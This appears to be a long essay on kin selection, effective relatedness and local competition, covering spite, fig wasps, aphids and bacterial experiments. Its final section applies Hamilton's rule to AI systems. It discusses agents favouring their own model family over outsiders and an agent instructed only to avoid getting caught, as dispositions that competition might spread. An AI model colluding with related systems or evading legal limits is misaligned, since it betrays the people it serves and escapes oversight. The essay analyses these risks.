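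The new expression is the frequency formula with the competitors' average in place of the whole population's. If a share p of the whole population carries the allele, a recipient of relatedness r carries it with probability p + r(1 − p), and a competitor of average relatedness R carries it with probability p + R(1 − p). The helper's own frequency is 1. Subtracting the competitors' frequency from the recipient's leaves (r − R)(1 − p), and subtracting it from the helper's leaves (1 − R)(1 − p). Dividing the first difference by the second gives (r − R)/(1 − R), which does not depend on p.

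The two honeybee queens are the only competitors for the vacant position. A queen's relatedness is 1 to herself and 0.25 to her half-sister, so R is 0.625 and effective relatedness is (0.25 − 0.625)/(1 − 0.625), or −1. Full sisters among honeybees have a relatedness of 0.75, so for them R would be 0.875 and effective relatedness would still be −1. It is −1 for any two rivals for a single place unless they are genetically identical, in which case the expression is 0/0 and it makes no difference to any allele which of them wins.

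Frank reached the same principle in the early 1980s while studying the sex ratios of fig wasps. In some species, males compete for mates inside the fig where they hatched. Frank solved long population-genetic models of this competition and found that the results had a simple interpretation: an extra son is worth less to a mother the more closely related she is to her sons' competitors.

Different actors in the same event can need different averages. Pizzari and Foster write mainly about sperm, and they treat a mated female as the whole population for a sperm cell, because that is where sperm compete. Two sperm from the same male have a relatedness of one-half by the usual measure. If the female has mated only once, every competitor is equally close, so R is also one-half and effective relatedness is zero. If she has mated with two unrelated males who contributed equally, R is 0.25. Effective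 relatedness is then (0.5 − 0.25)/(1 − 0.25), or one-third, for sperm from the same male and minus one-third for sperm from the other. With ten such males the figures are 0.47 and −0.05. Pizzari and Foster conclude that a sperm cell from a male in the minority does better by helping its brothers than by harming the rest, since it is easier to support a few than to knock out many. Males compete with all the other males in the species, so their average is that of the species, and a male gains nothing when his sperm fight one another. If sperm harmed the female, they would also affect competition with sperm in other females, and the calculation for sperm would have to include those too.

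### The scale of competition

Competition is usually partly local and partly global. Let a be the share of competition within the helper's own group, and suppose that the helper is related to the group's members by r. The remaining competitors come from the whole population, and their average relatedness to the helper is zero. The helper's average relatedness to all its competitors, R, is then ar, and effective relatedness is (r − ar)/(1 − ar). For siblings, r is one-half, so effective relatedness is one-half when a is 0, one-third when a is one-half, and zero when a is 1.

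| Share of competition that is local (a) | Competitors' average relatedness (R) | Effective relatedness | Benefit needed for each unit of cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.50 | More than 2 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.33 | More than 3 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0 | No benefit is enough |

The siblings in every row have the same parents, so a pedigree or a DNA test would give the same result for each row. If an animal gives up one offspring so that its sibling can raise three more, the helping allele stays at the same frequency when half the competition is local and declines when more than half is.

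Hamilton had seen the problem in 1964. He pointed out that young mammals in one womb share a fixed supply of their mother's nourishment, so what one gives up mostly goes to another and the litter as a whole gains little. Their kinship is certain, but a is close to 1. Platt and Bever, in *Kin competition and the evolution of cooperation* (2009), think this may explain why siblings so often fight in the womb or the nest.

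*Kin Selection in the RNA World* (Levin and West, 2017) uses the same parameter in a model of the origin of life. Many biologists think that the first replicators were RNA molecules, some of which could fold up and act as enzymes that copied others. A folded molecule may be unavailable for copying, so helping to copy others is a kind of altruism. Slow diffusion keeps copies near their originals, so the neighbours that an enzyme copies are likely to be its relatives. These neighbours also compete with it for raw materials and space on a surface. In the model, helping evolves only if rb − c − ar(b − c) is positive, which is the condition above with R replaced by ar.

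The model also gives the share of a molecule's copies that should become enzymes. With r = 0.5, b = 4 and c = 1, the share is about 17 per cent when competition is entirely global, about 6 per cent when half of it is local, and zero when all of it is local. Levin and West expect much of the competition among early RNA to have been local. They argue that cooperation therefore needed some way to separate where molecules help from where they compete, such as droplets that carry the copies elsewhere.

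### Taylor's cancellation

Hamilton also suggested in 1964 that altruism might evolve without organisms recognising their relatives, because many organisms never move far from their birthplace. In such a population, which he called viscous, neighbours are relatives, which favours altruism, but they are also competitors, which works against it. David Wilson and two colleagues simulated organisms on a grid and found that the two effects seemed to balance exactly. Taylor's *Altruism in viscous populations* (1992) then proved that they balance exactly in a population divided into patches.

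Each patch has room for N breeding females. A helpful female loses c, and all the females on the patch, herself included, share the benefit b equally. The females have many offspring and die. Each daughter either stays on the patch, with probability s, or moves to a distant one where she has no relatives. Finally, the daughters on each patch, native and immigrant, compete for its N places.

The simplest case is asexual reproduction, in which daughters are clones of their mothers. Two different females breeding on a patch can be relatives only if both were born there, which has probability s². If they were, each is a random member of the previous generation's young on that patch. An extra daughter produced by a female's help displaces a relative of the helper only if the daughter stays on the patch and the competitor she pushes out was also born there. Each of these conditions has probability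 s, and when both hold, the competitor is another random member of the patch's young. The helper is therefore equally related to a neighbour and to a displaced competitor, so r equals R in the formula and effective relatedness is zero.

With ten females to a patch, relatedness between neighbours is 0.03 if half the daughters stay, 0.30 if 90 per cent stay and 0.83 if 99 per cent stay. The relatedness of the displaced competitors rises in step, so the condition for help to spread doesn't change. The helper's own share of the benefit, b/N, must exceed her cost, c. An act that costs 1 and brings the patch a total of 9 won't spread, even among females whose relatedness is 0.83. Taylor found the same threshold for sexual organisms, including those with the genetic system of ants and bees.

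The proof assumes an infinite population and weak selection. It also assumes that all adults die in each generation, that daughters disperse independently of one another, that a patch has room for N breeders however helpful they are, and that help comes after the females have dispersed and settled.

Taylor himself pointed out that the result depends on when the help is given. Suppose the young help one another before they disperse. Some then leave to compete with strangers, so the competitors are less closely related to the helper than the recipients were. With ten mothers and five young each, an act that costs the helper 1 and gives 11 in total to the fifty young will spread, although the helper's own share is only 0.22. Effective relatedness here is one-tenth, whatever proportion of the young leave.

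Survival from one generation to the next also upsets the balance. In *Natural selection of altruism in inelastic viscous homogeneous populations*, Grafen and Archetti (2008) reach this conclusion by working out how far away the losers live. If an animal saves its neighbour's life, the losers are those whose young would have filled the vacancy, and they live one dispersal step from the neighbour. If it helps the neighbour have more young, these disperse and compete with young from elsewhere, so the losers live two steps away. Selection favours helping when the losers live beyond a break-even distance. When all adults die in each generation, that distance is two steps, which gives Taylor's result for help with breeding. When some adults survive, it shrinks towards one step, so selection favours help with breeding, whose losers are still two steps away.

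Grafen and Archetti call the balance a knife-edge. If the losers are closer to the recipient than the break-even distance, selection favours harming neighbours. If they are further away, it favours helping them. Their account also explains a puzzling result in computer models that replace one individual at a time. Altruism can evolve when a death comes first and the neighbours compete to fill the gap, but not when a birth comes first and a random neighbour dies to make room. The order matters only because it changes how far the losers are from the recipient.

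The departure from zero can be small. In *Antisocial rewarding in structured populations*, dos Santos and Peña (2017) combine kinship and local competition in a single coefficient and give formulas for it in several population models. In a population with very many patches of N individuals, where one individual dies at a time and a fraction m of the young migrate, the coefficient is (1 − m)/(N + 1 − m). With patches of ten and one young in ten migrating, it is about 0.08, so the total benefit to neighbours must be more than twelve times the cost. Even if migration almost stops, the benefit must be more than eleven times the cost. The required benefit is lower in small neighbourhoods. If each individual in a large population interacts and competes with only four neighbours, and deaths come before births, the benefit must be more than four times the cost.

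The most far-reaching exception arises when the number of places is not fixed. Platt and Bever argue that many cooperative acts raise the number of individuals a place can support, so extra offspring need not push out anyone nearby. Bacteria that release substances to collect iron, for example, can allow the whole colony to grow. Platt and Bever therefore expect this kind of cooperation to evolve more easily than sharing out a fixed stock, and they think the early models gave biologists too pessimistic a view because nearly all of them held local numbers constant. *Altruism in viscous populations revisited* (Whitlock and Van Dyken, 2011) re-examined Taylor's patch model and found that competition and altruism do not fully cancel even there.

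Even so, Taylor's result disposes of the idea that living among close relatives is enough to make helping them worthwhile.

### Counting the competition once

A biologist can correctly account for local competition in several ways. One is to keep the whole population as the reference and subtract the harm to displaced competitors as an extra cost. Another is to leave r alone and reduce b according to how local the competition is. A third, proposed by Queller, is to take the average from the competitors and leave b and c unchanged. Platt and Bever list all three and treat the choice as a matter of convenience.

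For siblings with b = 4 and c = 1, when half the competition is local, the sum with the whole population as the reference is 0.25. The act itself contributes 2 − 1, and the three competitors who lose their places subtract 0.25 × 3. With the competitors as the reference, effective relatedness is one-third and the sum is 4/3 − 1, or about 0.33. The second sum is the first divided by 1 − R. Both are positive, so the allele spreads.

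The correction for displaced competitors should be made only once. The effective relatedness of one-third already includes it, so also subtracting 0.75 gives −0.42 and wrongly implies that the allele will decline. It is just as easy to leave the correction out. If b were 2.5, the uncorrected rule would give 1.25 − 1 = 0.25 and predict that the allele spreads, when the true sum is −0.125.

The data can also cause a subtler form of double counting. In Krupp's derivation, b and c are the immediate effects of the act, before the extra young start to compete. A field biologist may instead count the offspring that survive to adulthood. Crowding has already reduced those numbers for the helper and the recipient, so subtracting the full displacement term would count that reduction twice. With such data, only losses among everyone else still need to be added.

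### Negative relatedness and spite

If some competitors are genetically closer to an individual than average, others must be more distant than average, and their relatedness to it is negative. Hamilton pointed out in 1970 that selection can therefore in principle favour spite, in which an animal lowers its own reproduction in order to lower another's. Harming the other animal makes b negative, and when r is also negative, rb is positive.

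Hamilton included the actor in the population that supplies the average, so relatedness to a random other member of a population of N is −1/(N − 1). Several later papers concluded that in small populations, where this figure is well below zero, animals should harm others indiscriminately. In one version, animals defend "super-territories", larger than they need, to keep others out.

Patel, West and Biernaskie (2020), in *Kin discrimination, negative relatedness, and how to distinguish between selfishness and spite*, reject that reading. Suppose that one animal in a population of five gives up one offspring to destroy five of a random neighbour's. Relatedness to the neighbour is −1/4, so rb is 5/4, which exceeds the cost of 1, and the harmful allele spreads. But the population has a fixed size, so the six lost offspring leave six places to fill. If all five animals share these equally, each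 gains 1.2, and the aggressor ends up 0.2 ahead. Harming the neighbour is therefore ordinary selfishness. Using −1/4 in Hamilton's version gives the correct prediction that the behaviour spreads, but it counts the aggressor's own share of the freed places as though it came through a relative.

To classify behaviour, Patel and colleagues therefore leave the actor out of the average. They compare the victim's genetic similarity to the actor with that of the others who gain from the victim's loss. An actor that attacks at random is, on average, as similar to its victims as to those who gain, so its relatedness to the victims is zero and it can benefit only directly. Reworking the super-territory model in this way did not change the best territory size, which is still inversely proportional to the number of animals. In the reworked model, though, the larger territory is favoured because the holder's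 own young face less competition. Limited dispersal did not change the best size either, because relatedness and local competition cancelled out, as they do in Taylor's model.

Spite in the strict sense requires an actor that can direct harm at those least like itself. Bacteria do this when they release toxins to which their own clone is immune. Suppose a cell gives up one offspring to release a toxin into a large group, where a share q of the cells are its clone mates and the rest are strangers. The toxin destroys ten offspring if the whole group consists of strangers, and proportionately fewer as the share of strangers falls. All members of the group then compete for the freed places.

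| Share of the group in the actor's clone | Strangers' relatedness to the actor | Offspring destroyed | Net gain to the clone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | −0.11 | 9 | 0 |
| 50% | −1 | 5 | 2 |
| 90% | −9 | 1 | 0.8 |

The poisoner loses in every row because it gets only a tiny share of the freed places in a large group. Spite does best at intermediate frequencies. When a clone is rare, most of the places it frees go to strangers, and when it already makes up most of the group, few strangers are left to poison, even though they are by far the least related to it. Relatedness in the last row is well below −1, so it cannot be a share of genes.

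The gain depends on local competition. If cells from everywhere could take the freed places, the clone would get almost none of them and would only lose fitness by making the toxin. Gardner and West argue in *Spite and the scale of competition* that local competition weakens selection for helping relatives and strengthens selection for harming non-relatives. Experiments on bacteria have since tested both predictions.

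Some theorists have wondered whether altruism and spite really differ. In a population of fixed size, any act that helps some individuals harms others, so the same allele could count as altruistic or spiteful. Krupp answers that the labels should depend on the primary effects. A bacterium that releases an iron-collecting substance directly benefits its neighbours, while one that releases a toxin directly damages them. Both may end up replacing strangers with clone mates, but selection has shaped the first molecule to feed cells and the second to kill them, and different conditions favour each. Clear cases of spite remain very rare outside such examples. *Investigating the effects of social information on spite in an online game* notes that it is difficult to rule out a later benefit to an apparently spiteful animal.

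### Hamilton's towns

In 1975 Hamilton applied relatedness to a population divided into "towns" that exchange the occasional migrant. People in a town intermarry, and the average relatedness between two random residents rises until it settles at about 1/(1 + 2M), where M is the number of migrants per generation. The size of the town hardly matters. Relatedness builds up more slowly in a large town, but migration also reduces it more slowly, because the same number of migrants makes up a smaller part of the town. With one migrant every two generations, M is one-half and random residents are as closely related as full siblings normally are. Hamilton therefore expected them to treat each other like siblings and to be strongly hostile to newcomers.

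Dawkins thought this could mislead unless carefully qualified, because "everything turns on what the altruism is being compared with". The figures below are for a haploid town at that level of migration, with a newcomer unrelated to anyone there.

| Other person | Relatedness with the whole population as reference | Relatedness with the town as reference |
|---|---|---|
| Full sibling | 0.75 | 0.5 |
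| Random resident | 0.5 | 0 |
| Newcomer | 0 | −1 |

Both columns put the three people in the same order, with the distances between them in the same proportion, but the zero point has moved. Residents look like kin in the middle column because the comparison includes outsiders. In the last column, residents count as unrelated to one another, siblings have the usual sibling relatedness, and the newcomer is as negatively related to a resident as one honeybee queen is to her rival. Dawkins's view was closer to the last column. He treated the high relatedness within a town as part of the background, and pointed out that fellow residents compete directly for food and other resources. Their behaviour towards one another would look altruistic compared with how they treat foreigners, but might look selfish or indifferent compared with how they treat their siblings.

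The columns give different predictions for costly help between residents who are not close relatives. If a town that prospers can grow, or send out settlers who take land from other towns, the losers live elsewhere and the middle column applies. A resident should then help any other whenever the benefit is more than twice the cost. If every town has a fixed food supply, one resident's extra children go hungry or crowd out a neighbour's, and no benefit is large enough to justify the cost. The patches Taylor analysed seventeen years later are towns of this second kind, except that a few migrants also compete, and his results support Dawkins.

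Dawkins also considered what would happen if migration stopped altogether. By Hamilton's formula, relatedness within a town would rise to 1, and all its residents would be completely devoted to one another. But residents would then compete only with each other, so a mutant who helped everyone in town would be helping rivals who lacked the mutation. Dawkins wrote that Hamilton's prediction would then amount to Washburn's fallacy.

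## Experiments on who competes with whom

Animals that stay near their birthplace live among relatives and also compete with them. If they rarely help each other, a biologist canneasily tell whether kinship has no effect or local competition has cancelled the effect. Testing the theory requires cases in which relatedness and the scale of competition vary independently.

### Fights between relatives

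Fig wasps develop inside figs. In many species the males have no wings, and they mate and die inside the fruit, while the mated females fly away. In some species the males have armoured bodies and huge mandibles that can cut off a rival's head, while in others they have no weapons and don't fight. Hamilton proposed in 1979 that kinship explains the difference. When one female lays all the eggs in a fruit, the competing males are brothers, and he expected brothers to fight less.

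This left out competition between brothers. All of a male's rivals are in the same fruit, so a male that spares one brother leaves fewer females for the rest. Effective relatedness is therefore zero, however many mothers laid eggs there. On this view, the amount of fighting should depend on how much a single mating matters, so males should fight hardest when the fruit contains few females.

In 2001 the evolutionary biologist Stuart West and four colleagues tested both predictions on 25 wasp species from seven kinds of wild Malaysian fig. The injury scale for males ran from half a point for a lost antenna to 8 points for a lost head, and species averages ranged from about 0.05 to 5.5. The team estimated relatedness from the sex ratio, since mothers produce a smaller proportion of sons when fewer of them share a fruit. Closely related species tend to fight alike whatever their circumstances,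 so the team used a family tree of the wasps to reduce the 25 species to 16 independent comparisons.

Relatedness explained 6 per cent of the variation in injuries, which could be due to chance (p = 0.33). The number of females per fruit explained 28 per cent (p = 0.03), and males injured each other more where females were scarce. The average number of females ranged from 1.7 to about 575 and was not correlated with the sex ratio, so the team could separate its effect from that of relatedness.

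Sixteen comparisons could easily miss a modest effect of kinship. The result for the share of males with the worst injuries was also weaker, and was significant only when the comparisons among pollinating wasps, which do not fight, were left out. In *Fighting in fig wasps*, Cook, Reuter and colleagues list other reasons why kinship might seem not to matter. Brothers may never meet in the same fig, or males may be unable to recognise their brothers. The second possibility is less of a problem for a comparison between species, because selection could make a whole species more peaceful even if males could not identify their brothers.

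Experiments within a species do face that problem. *Male-male lethal combat in the quasi-gregarious parasitoid Anastatus disparis* reports that males of another wasp species fought relatives and non-relatives alike when both were in the arena, but males that cannot recognise kin would do the same. The pattern also doesn't hold in every species. *Male–male aggression peaks at intermediate relatedness in a social spider mite* reports that males fight most when some of their rivals are relatives and others are not, which is closer to the theory of spite than to either prediction about fig wasps.

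Horned aphids of the species *Astegopteryx bambusae* fight over feeding sites, even with members of their own clone. They live on bamboo leaves and reproduce there without mating, so a leaf may hold many copies of the same female. An aphid looking for a site butts and clasps one that is already feeding, and the loser has to go elsewhere. Winning can save an aphid between 20 minutes and several hours of work. Uematsu, Yang and Foster (2025), in *The kin-selected context of dueling in horned aphids*, watched 23 colonies in Taiwan for half an hour each and saw 111 duels. They genotyped 75 of the pairs, and in 42 of these (56 per cent) both aphids belonged to the same clone.

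Duelling aphids had an average relatedness of 0.79, about the same as pairs picked at random from the same colonies. Relatedness had no detectable effect on whom an aphid attacked, how long the duel lasted or who won. Duels between clone mates averaged 3.1 minutes and other duels 2.5 minutes, a difference that could be due to chance. Age mattered much more, with the older and larger aphid winning 50 of the 60 duels between aphids of different ages.

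Uematsu and colleagues interpret the duels as cooperation. Because the duels are short and nobody gets hurt, they may be a quick and safe way for two aphids to find out which is older. If the younger one gives up its place to a relative that is closer to reproducing, the whole clone benefits. However, the team concedes that cooperative duels are hard to distinguish from ordinary selfish contests, which the larger animal usually wins.

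The figure of 0.79 doesn't settle the matter either, because the standard method measures relatedness against the whole sample, which came from many colonies. The duellists are no more alike than other pairs on their leaf, so their relatedness is close to zero if they compete within the leaf. The cooperative explanation works only if a good part of the winner's extra offspring displace aphids elsewhere, and the study did not measure where those offspring go.

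### Sharing iron

Bacteria allow a more direct test, because an experimenter can decide which cells live together and which compete. *Pseudomonas aeruginosa*, which often infects the lungs of people with cystic fibrosis, needs iron, and its hosts withhold it. The bacterium releases molecules called siderophores that bind iron, and any nearby cell can absorb the bound iron. Some mutants don't make the main siderophore. They outgrow normal cells when iron is plentiful, because they don't use resources to make it. When iron is scarce, they grow poorly on their own but do well beside producers.

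Ashleigh Griffin, Stuart West and Angus Buckling used these strains in 2004 to vary relatedness and competition independently. They set up 16 populations, four for each combination of high or low relatedness with local or global competition. Each population had 12 tubes and started with equal numbers of producers and mutants. They founded each tube with one clone for high relatedness and two for low relatedness. The cells grew for a day, about seven generations, before the researchers picked founders for the next set of tubes. Under global competition, they first mixed the contents of all the tubes, so a tube that had grown more cells supplied more founders. Under local competition, every tube supplied the same number, so a productive tube had no advantage. They repeated this six times and counted the strains by colour, since producers form green colonies and mutants form white ones.

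Producers did better when relatedness was high and also when competition was global. Relatedness made less difference when competition was local, as the theory predicts. The two factors and their interaction explained 94 per cent of the variation in the final share of producers.

The four combinations fit the formula for effective relatedness. When each tube held one clone and the tubes competed, a producer's help went only to other producers, and producers became more common. When each tube held one clone but supplied a fixed number of founders, every cell's competitors were its own copies. The formula then gives 0/0, and the frequencies did not change significantly. When two randomly chosen clones founded each tube, relatedness was one-half with the whole population as the reference, but the mutants shared the iron and also competed with the producers beside them. The mutants became more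 common under both kinds of competition, although by less when the tubes competed.

The treatments were only relatively local or global, since cells in one tube always compete for the same nutrients. The experiment also used just two strains in laboratory tubes, with no other species. In *No effect of intraspecific relatedness on public goods cooperation*, O'Brien, Hesse and colleagues (2018) put *Pseudomonas* strains in a more complex community and found that relatedness within the species had no effect on cooperation. In their model, this is because other species also use the siderophores, so it matters less whether a producer's neighbours of its own species carry the same allele.

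Griffin and her colleagues thought that their result might matter for medicine. Siderophores help the bacteria grow inside a host, and *The adaptive evolution of virulence*, a review, notes that infections that depend on such cooperation tend to be more harmful when the parasites are closely related. A programme that reduced transmission between patients might make competition among the bacteria more local and so select for fewer siderophores and milder disease, but only if it left relatedness much the same.

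### Soldiers that kill their brothers

Competition can also make it worthwhile to attack a sibling. Some parasitoid wasps, whose larvae eat other insects from the inside, are polyembryonic, so one egg divides into many genetically identical embryos. In *Copidosoma floridanum*, a single host may contain a clone of sisters and a clone of their brothers, with 600 or more wasps in all. A minority of the larvae become soldiers, which have enlarged mandibles, never mature, and die when their siblings consume the host. In 2004 David Giron and Michael Strand found that soldiers attack larvae more often the less closely related they are. Soldiers stopped discriminating when the experimenters removed the membrane that surrounds each larva, so the membrane seems to carry the cue.

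Biologists have suggested that the soldiers protect the whole brood, for instance against larvae of other species. They have also suggested that each sex uses its soldiers to change the sex ratio in its own favour, since a female is more closely related to her clonal sisters than to her brothers. Gardner, Hardy and colleagues (2007) modelled both ideas in *Spiteful Soldiers and Sex Ratio Conflict in Polyembryonic Parasitoid Wasps*. They found that most soldiers should be male if soldiers mainly defend the brood, and female if they mainly fight over the sex ratio. In *C. floridanum* and its relatives, nearly all soldiers are female. These soldiers prefer to kill males, and as few as 10 per cent of the surviving adults are male.

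The model also predicts when a female should become a soldier. Suppose the wasps outbreed and the sexes are equally common. If a clonal sister counts as 1, then a brother counts as 0.25 and the average larva in the host counts as 0.625. A soldier that kills n brothers loses 0.25n through them and 1 through her own sterility. These deaths, including her own, leave food for n + 1 larvae. If a share s of that food goes to others in the same host, she gains 0.625 × s × (n + 1). The table shows how the result depends on s, which measures how local the competition is.

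| Share of freed food that stays in the host (s) | Brother's relatedness relative to competitors | Brothers a soldier must kill |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | Killing never pays |
| 0.4 | 0 | Killing never pays |
| 0.5 | −0.09 | More than 11 |
| 0.8 | −0.5 | More than 2 |
| 1 | −1 | More than 1 |

The brother is the same in every row. Under Hamilton's rule, his sister should help him in the first row whenever the benefit to him is more than four times her cost. In the last row, she should give up her own reproduction to kill two brothers like him.

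The soldier's behaviour could also be called altruism towards third parties, because her sacrifice benefits the surviving larvae, most of which are her sisters. Gardner and colleagues show that the algebra permits this description. If relatedness is measured relative to the victims instead of the competitors, a brother has a relatedness of zero and, when s is 1, the average survivor has a relatedness of 0.5. Since n + 1 larvae benefit, soldiering is then worthwhile if 0.5 × (n + 1) exceeds 1, which again means more than one dead brother.

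Observing how far the behaviour spreads therefore cannot decide between the two descriptions. Gardner and colleagues prefer to call the behaviour spite, partly because a population's average is a more natural zero point than one's brothers. They also think the label helps biologists look for the right conditions, which differ for harm and help. For example, many situations favour helping all one's neighbours indiscriminately, but situations that favour harming them all are very hard to find.

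The model assumes that one mother lays in each host, so it leaves out conflict between unrelated broods. Soldiers may also do more than one job. *C. floridanum* produces two types of soldier. The early ones specialise in fighting siblings, while the later ones do more to defend against other species.

Wasp soldiers apparently recognise their negative relatives by the membrane, and people may be able to use faces. *Kin recognition*, by Krupp, DeBruine and colleagues, tested this with "negatively self-resembling" faces, which differ from the average face in the opposite direction from the participant's own. Human faces are alike in most respects, so a resemblance between two faces is noticeable only relative to the average. Participants judged how attractive the faces were as short-term and long-term partners. To allow for some faces being better looking than others, Krupp and colleagues paired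 each participant with another person who judged the same images. They concluded that people can perceive negative as well as positive relatedness. But participants gave up nothing by judging photographs, and the faces were not those of competitors, so the study supports an ability to recognise negative relatives but does not show whether people would harm them at a loss to themselves.

### Poisoning neighbours

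*Pseudomonas aeruginosa* makes toxins called bacteriocins, which kill other strains of the species but spare the producer's own clone, so the producer doesn't need to recognise its relatives. Making the toxin lowers a cell's own fitness, and the cells that release it probably burst. In *Spite and virulence in the bacterium Pseudomonas aeruginosa* (2009), Inglis, Gardner and colleagues tested when producers have an advantage and found that it is greatest when they are neither rare nor dominant.

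Inglis, Roberts and colleagues (2011), in *Spite and the Scale of Competition in Pseudomonas aeruginosa*, repeated the test with producers making up between 0.1 and 99 per cent of the starting mixture. They let each mixture grow for four days and ran six replicates. Producers could invade from a share of 1 per cent, and they did best when the two strains started out equal. When producers were very rare, they killed too few rivals to make up for the growth they lost by making the toxin. The strains differ in other genes as well, so the team also tested a mutant of the producer that could not make the toxin. It had no significant advantage over the sensitive strain in a shared tube. In separate tubes, the sensitive strain grew faster than the producer, which confirmed that making the toxin slows growth.

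Earlier theory had considered only toxin alleles that are very rare in the whole population, so the team first worked out what should happen when such alleles are common. In their model, two randomly chosen cells start each patch. The table uses one of their examples, in which the toxin reduces its producer's growth by 1 per cent and a sensitive neighbour's by 10 per cent.

| Producers in the whole population | Producers' advantage, local competition | Producers' advantage, global competition |
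|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4.5% | −0.9% |
| 10% | 4.1% | 0 |
| 50% | 2.3% | 2.0% |
| 90% | 0.5% | 0.8% |

A rare producer gains only if competition is local, as earlier theory had predicted. Once producers are common, sensitive cells everywhere are likely to have a toxin producer nearby, so producers gain even under global competition. The scale of competition hardly matters when producers make up 50 per cent of the population, so its effect was difficult to test for at that frequency.

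The team chose it anyway, partly because changes are easier to measure when both strains are common. They crossed high and intermediate relatedness with local and global competition, almost as Griffin and her colleagues had done for siderophores. They ran the experiment for five rounds, with six replicates. Producers did better at intermediate relatedness and under local competition, though the effect of competition was smaller than the large effect of relatedness.

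| Founders of each tube | Competition | Siderophore producers (2004) | Toxin producers (2011) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One clone | Global | Increased | Died out |
| One clone | Local | No significant change | No significant change |
| Two clones | Global | Decreased | Increased |
| Two clones | Local | Decreased | Increased |

Toxin producers alone in a tube had no sensitive cells to kill, but making the toxin still slowed their growth, so under global competition they lost to the faster-growing tubes of the sensitive strain. The second row is a useful control because neither experiment had any differences there for selection to act on, and neither found a change.

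Real infections are more complicated, because the conditions that favour toxins also favour cells that use siderophores without making them. Inglis, Brown and Buckling (2012) studied competition between these two strategies in *Spite versus cheats*. *Antagonistic interactions peak at intermediate genetic distance in clinical and laboratory strains* reports that strains harm each other most when they are moderately different. Close relatives of a producer tend to be immune to its toxin, and bacteriocins are usually too specific to kill very distant strains.

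The two crossed experiments used the same producer strain but set it against different rivals and tracked different traits, so neither followed a single pair of cells from helping to harming. Still, they show that selection within one species reversed when the experimenters changed only which cells shared a tube and which tubes competed. Under global competition, a bacterium surrounded by its own clone gained by feeding its neighbours. When a second clone shared the tube and competition was local, selection acted against feeding neighbours and favoured poisoning them.

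## AI systems that share architectures and training data

In the bacterial experiments, researchers knew which strain shared iron or released a toxin, how its cells multiplied and which cells lost when others gained. AI systems have no genes, so we have to decide what corresponds to an allele, a copy and a competitor before we can calculate how related two systems are. The systems discussed here are mostly language models, which learn from enormous amounts of text to predict what comes next, and agents, which use language models to carry out tasks like writing software or buying goods.

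### What could play the part of an allele

In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety argues that AI development already meets the geneticist Richard Lewontin's conditions for natural selection: individuals vary, later ones resemble earlier ones, and some variants spread faster than others. He also points out that Price's equation contains no reference to genetics, so it can describe anything that varies and leaves successors.

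A model's weights are the numbers that training adjusts, often billions of them. Copying weights resembles cloning, since every instance of a model uses the same ones. Developers also change weights by fine-tuning, or further training on a smaller set of examples, so one published model can have many slightly different descendants. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) traces these family trees among two million models on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, and reports that members of a family resemble one another significantly in the traits their documentation lists. The whole set of weights is more like a genome than an allele, but a single weight rarely has an effect that anyone could name.

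Two companies that train on the same web pages may give their models the same habits, even if neither has copied the other's weights. A company can also train its model on text that another company's model wrote. Hendrycks argues that something carries over from earlier models even when developers train a new one from scratch, because they reuse successful datasets, training environments and architectures (the overall designs of networks).

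Prompts are the written instructions a company or user gives a model. They're the easiest part of an agent to copy and change, and two agents with identical weights can behave quite differently if only one is told to bargain hard. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) therefore suggests that researchers compare agents' complete configurations, which include the instructions, memory, tools and past interactions as well as the model.

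The x in Price's equation can be any score, so an agent can count as 1 if it has a certain disposition and 0 if it lacks it, whatever combination of weights, data and prompts produced the disposition. One example is a tendency to pass paid work to agents of one's own model family when an outsider would do it just as well. Dawkins's allele for bad teeth counted as an allele for altruism on the same principle.

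An AI agent's fitness is the number of copies or successors it leaves. Hendrycks defines fitness as the degree to which a system propagates, including through imitation by rivals. In his example, Microsoft replaced Internet Explorer with a browser built on the same underlying technology as Google's Chrome, so Chrome's design spread through a competitor's product. An agent's competitors are the systems that lose work, customers or computing power when it gains them. They could be every model on sale, or only the candidates that one developer is considering for its next release.

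To reach Hamilton's rule, we set aside the term in Price's equation for changes between parent and offspring. That step is less safe for AI systems, because developers make such changes deliberately and all the time. Suppose that 91.5 per cent of agents have a disposition and that selection raises the share to 92 per cent. If the next update removes the disposition from one carrier in fifty, the share falls to about 90.2 per cent, even though carriers did better than the rest.

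### Breeding or natural selection

Hendrycks predicts that competition among companies and armies will favour selfish AI systems, meaning systems that spread at the expense of others, whether or not they intend to. In *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Boudry and Friederich agree that AI development meets Lewontin's conditions, but they regard these as a bare minimum that very different processes can meet. Following the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, they treat natural selection as a matter of degree. In the clearest cases, organisms inherit their traits from a few parents and change in small steps, and nobody plans the result. AI developers, by contrast, borrow features from one another and sometimes replace a design wholesale. Most importantly for Boudry and Friederich, developers choose what to build and release with some idea of how it will behave.

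Boudry and Friederich think AI development is more like the breeding of domestic animals than like blind selection. Dogs vary, inherit their traits and differ in how many young they leave, but most breeds are meek and obedient because people kill aggressive dogs or stop them from breeding. Boudry and Friederich don't equate domesticated with safe, since some breeders want vicious dogs and an army may want lethal machines. They object that Hendrycks uses the minimal definition of natural selection to show that it applies to AI, then draws conclusions that hold only for blind selection. They note that GPT-4 did not bring about GPT-5 by competing with other models in the wild.

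I think relatedness still has meaning under breeding, because Price's equation depends on how many copies are made, not on who decides to make them. Breeders affect the other terms in Hamilton's rule, b and c. Suppose an agent passes work to similar agents, its relatedness to them is 0.4, and the habit loses it one deployed copy and gains them three. Then rb is 1.2, which exceeds the c of 1, and the habit spreads. If the developer notices and withdraws a further 0.3 copies for each agent with the habit, c rises to 1.3 and the habit declines, although relatedness is still 0.4.

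Borrowing between developers directly affects how related their models are. Two models from different companies may share a disposition because both learned it from the same data, much as microbes can share a transferred gene. Two descendants of one model may differ in that disposition because a customer fine-tuned one of them. Model family is therefore a weaker guide to relatedness than kinship is in animals.

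The main reply to the breeding argument is that companies face market pressure. Hendrycks imagines one firm that instructs its agent never to break the law and another that only tells its agent not to get caught. The second agent has more options and will sometimes outperform the first. He adds that a system may spread because it appears useful, whether or not it is. Buyers select for visible results, and other dispositions can spread with them.

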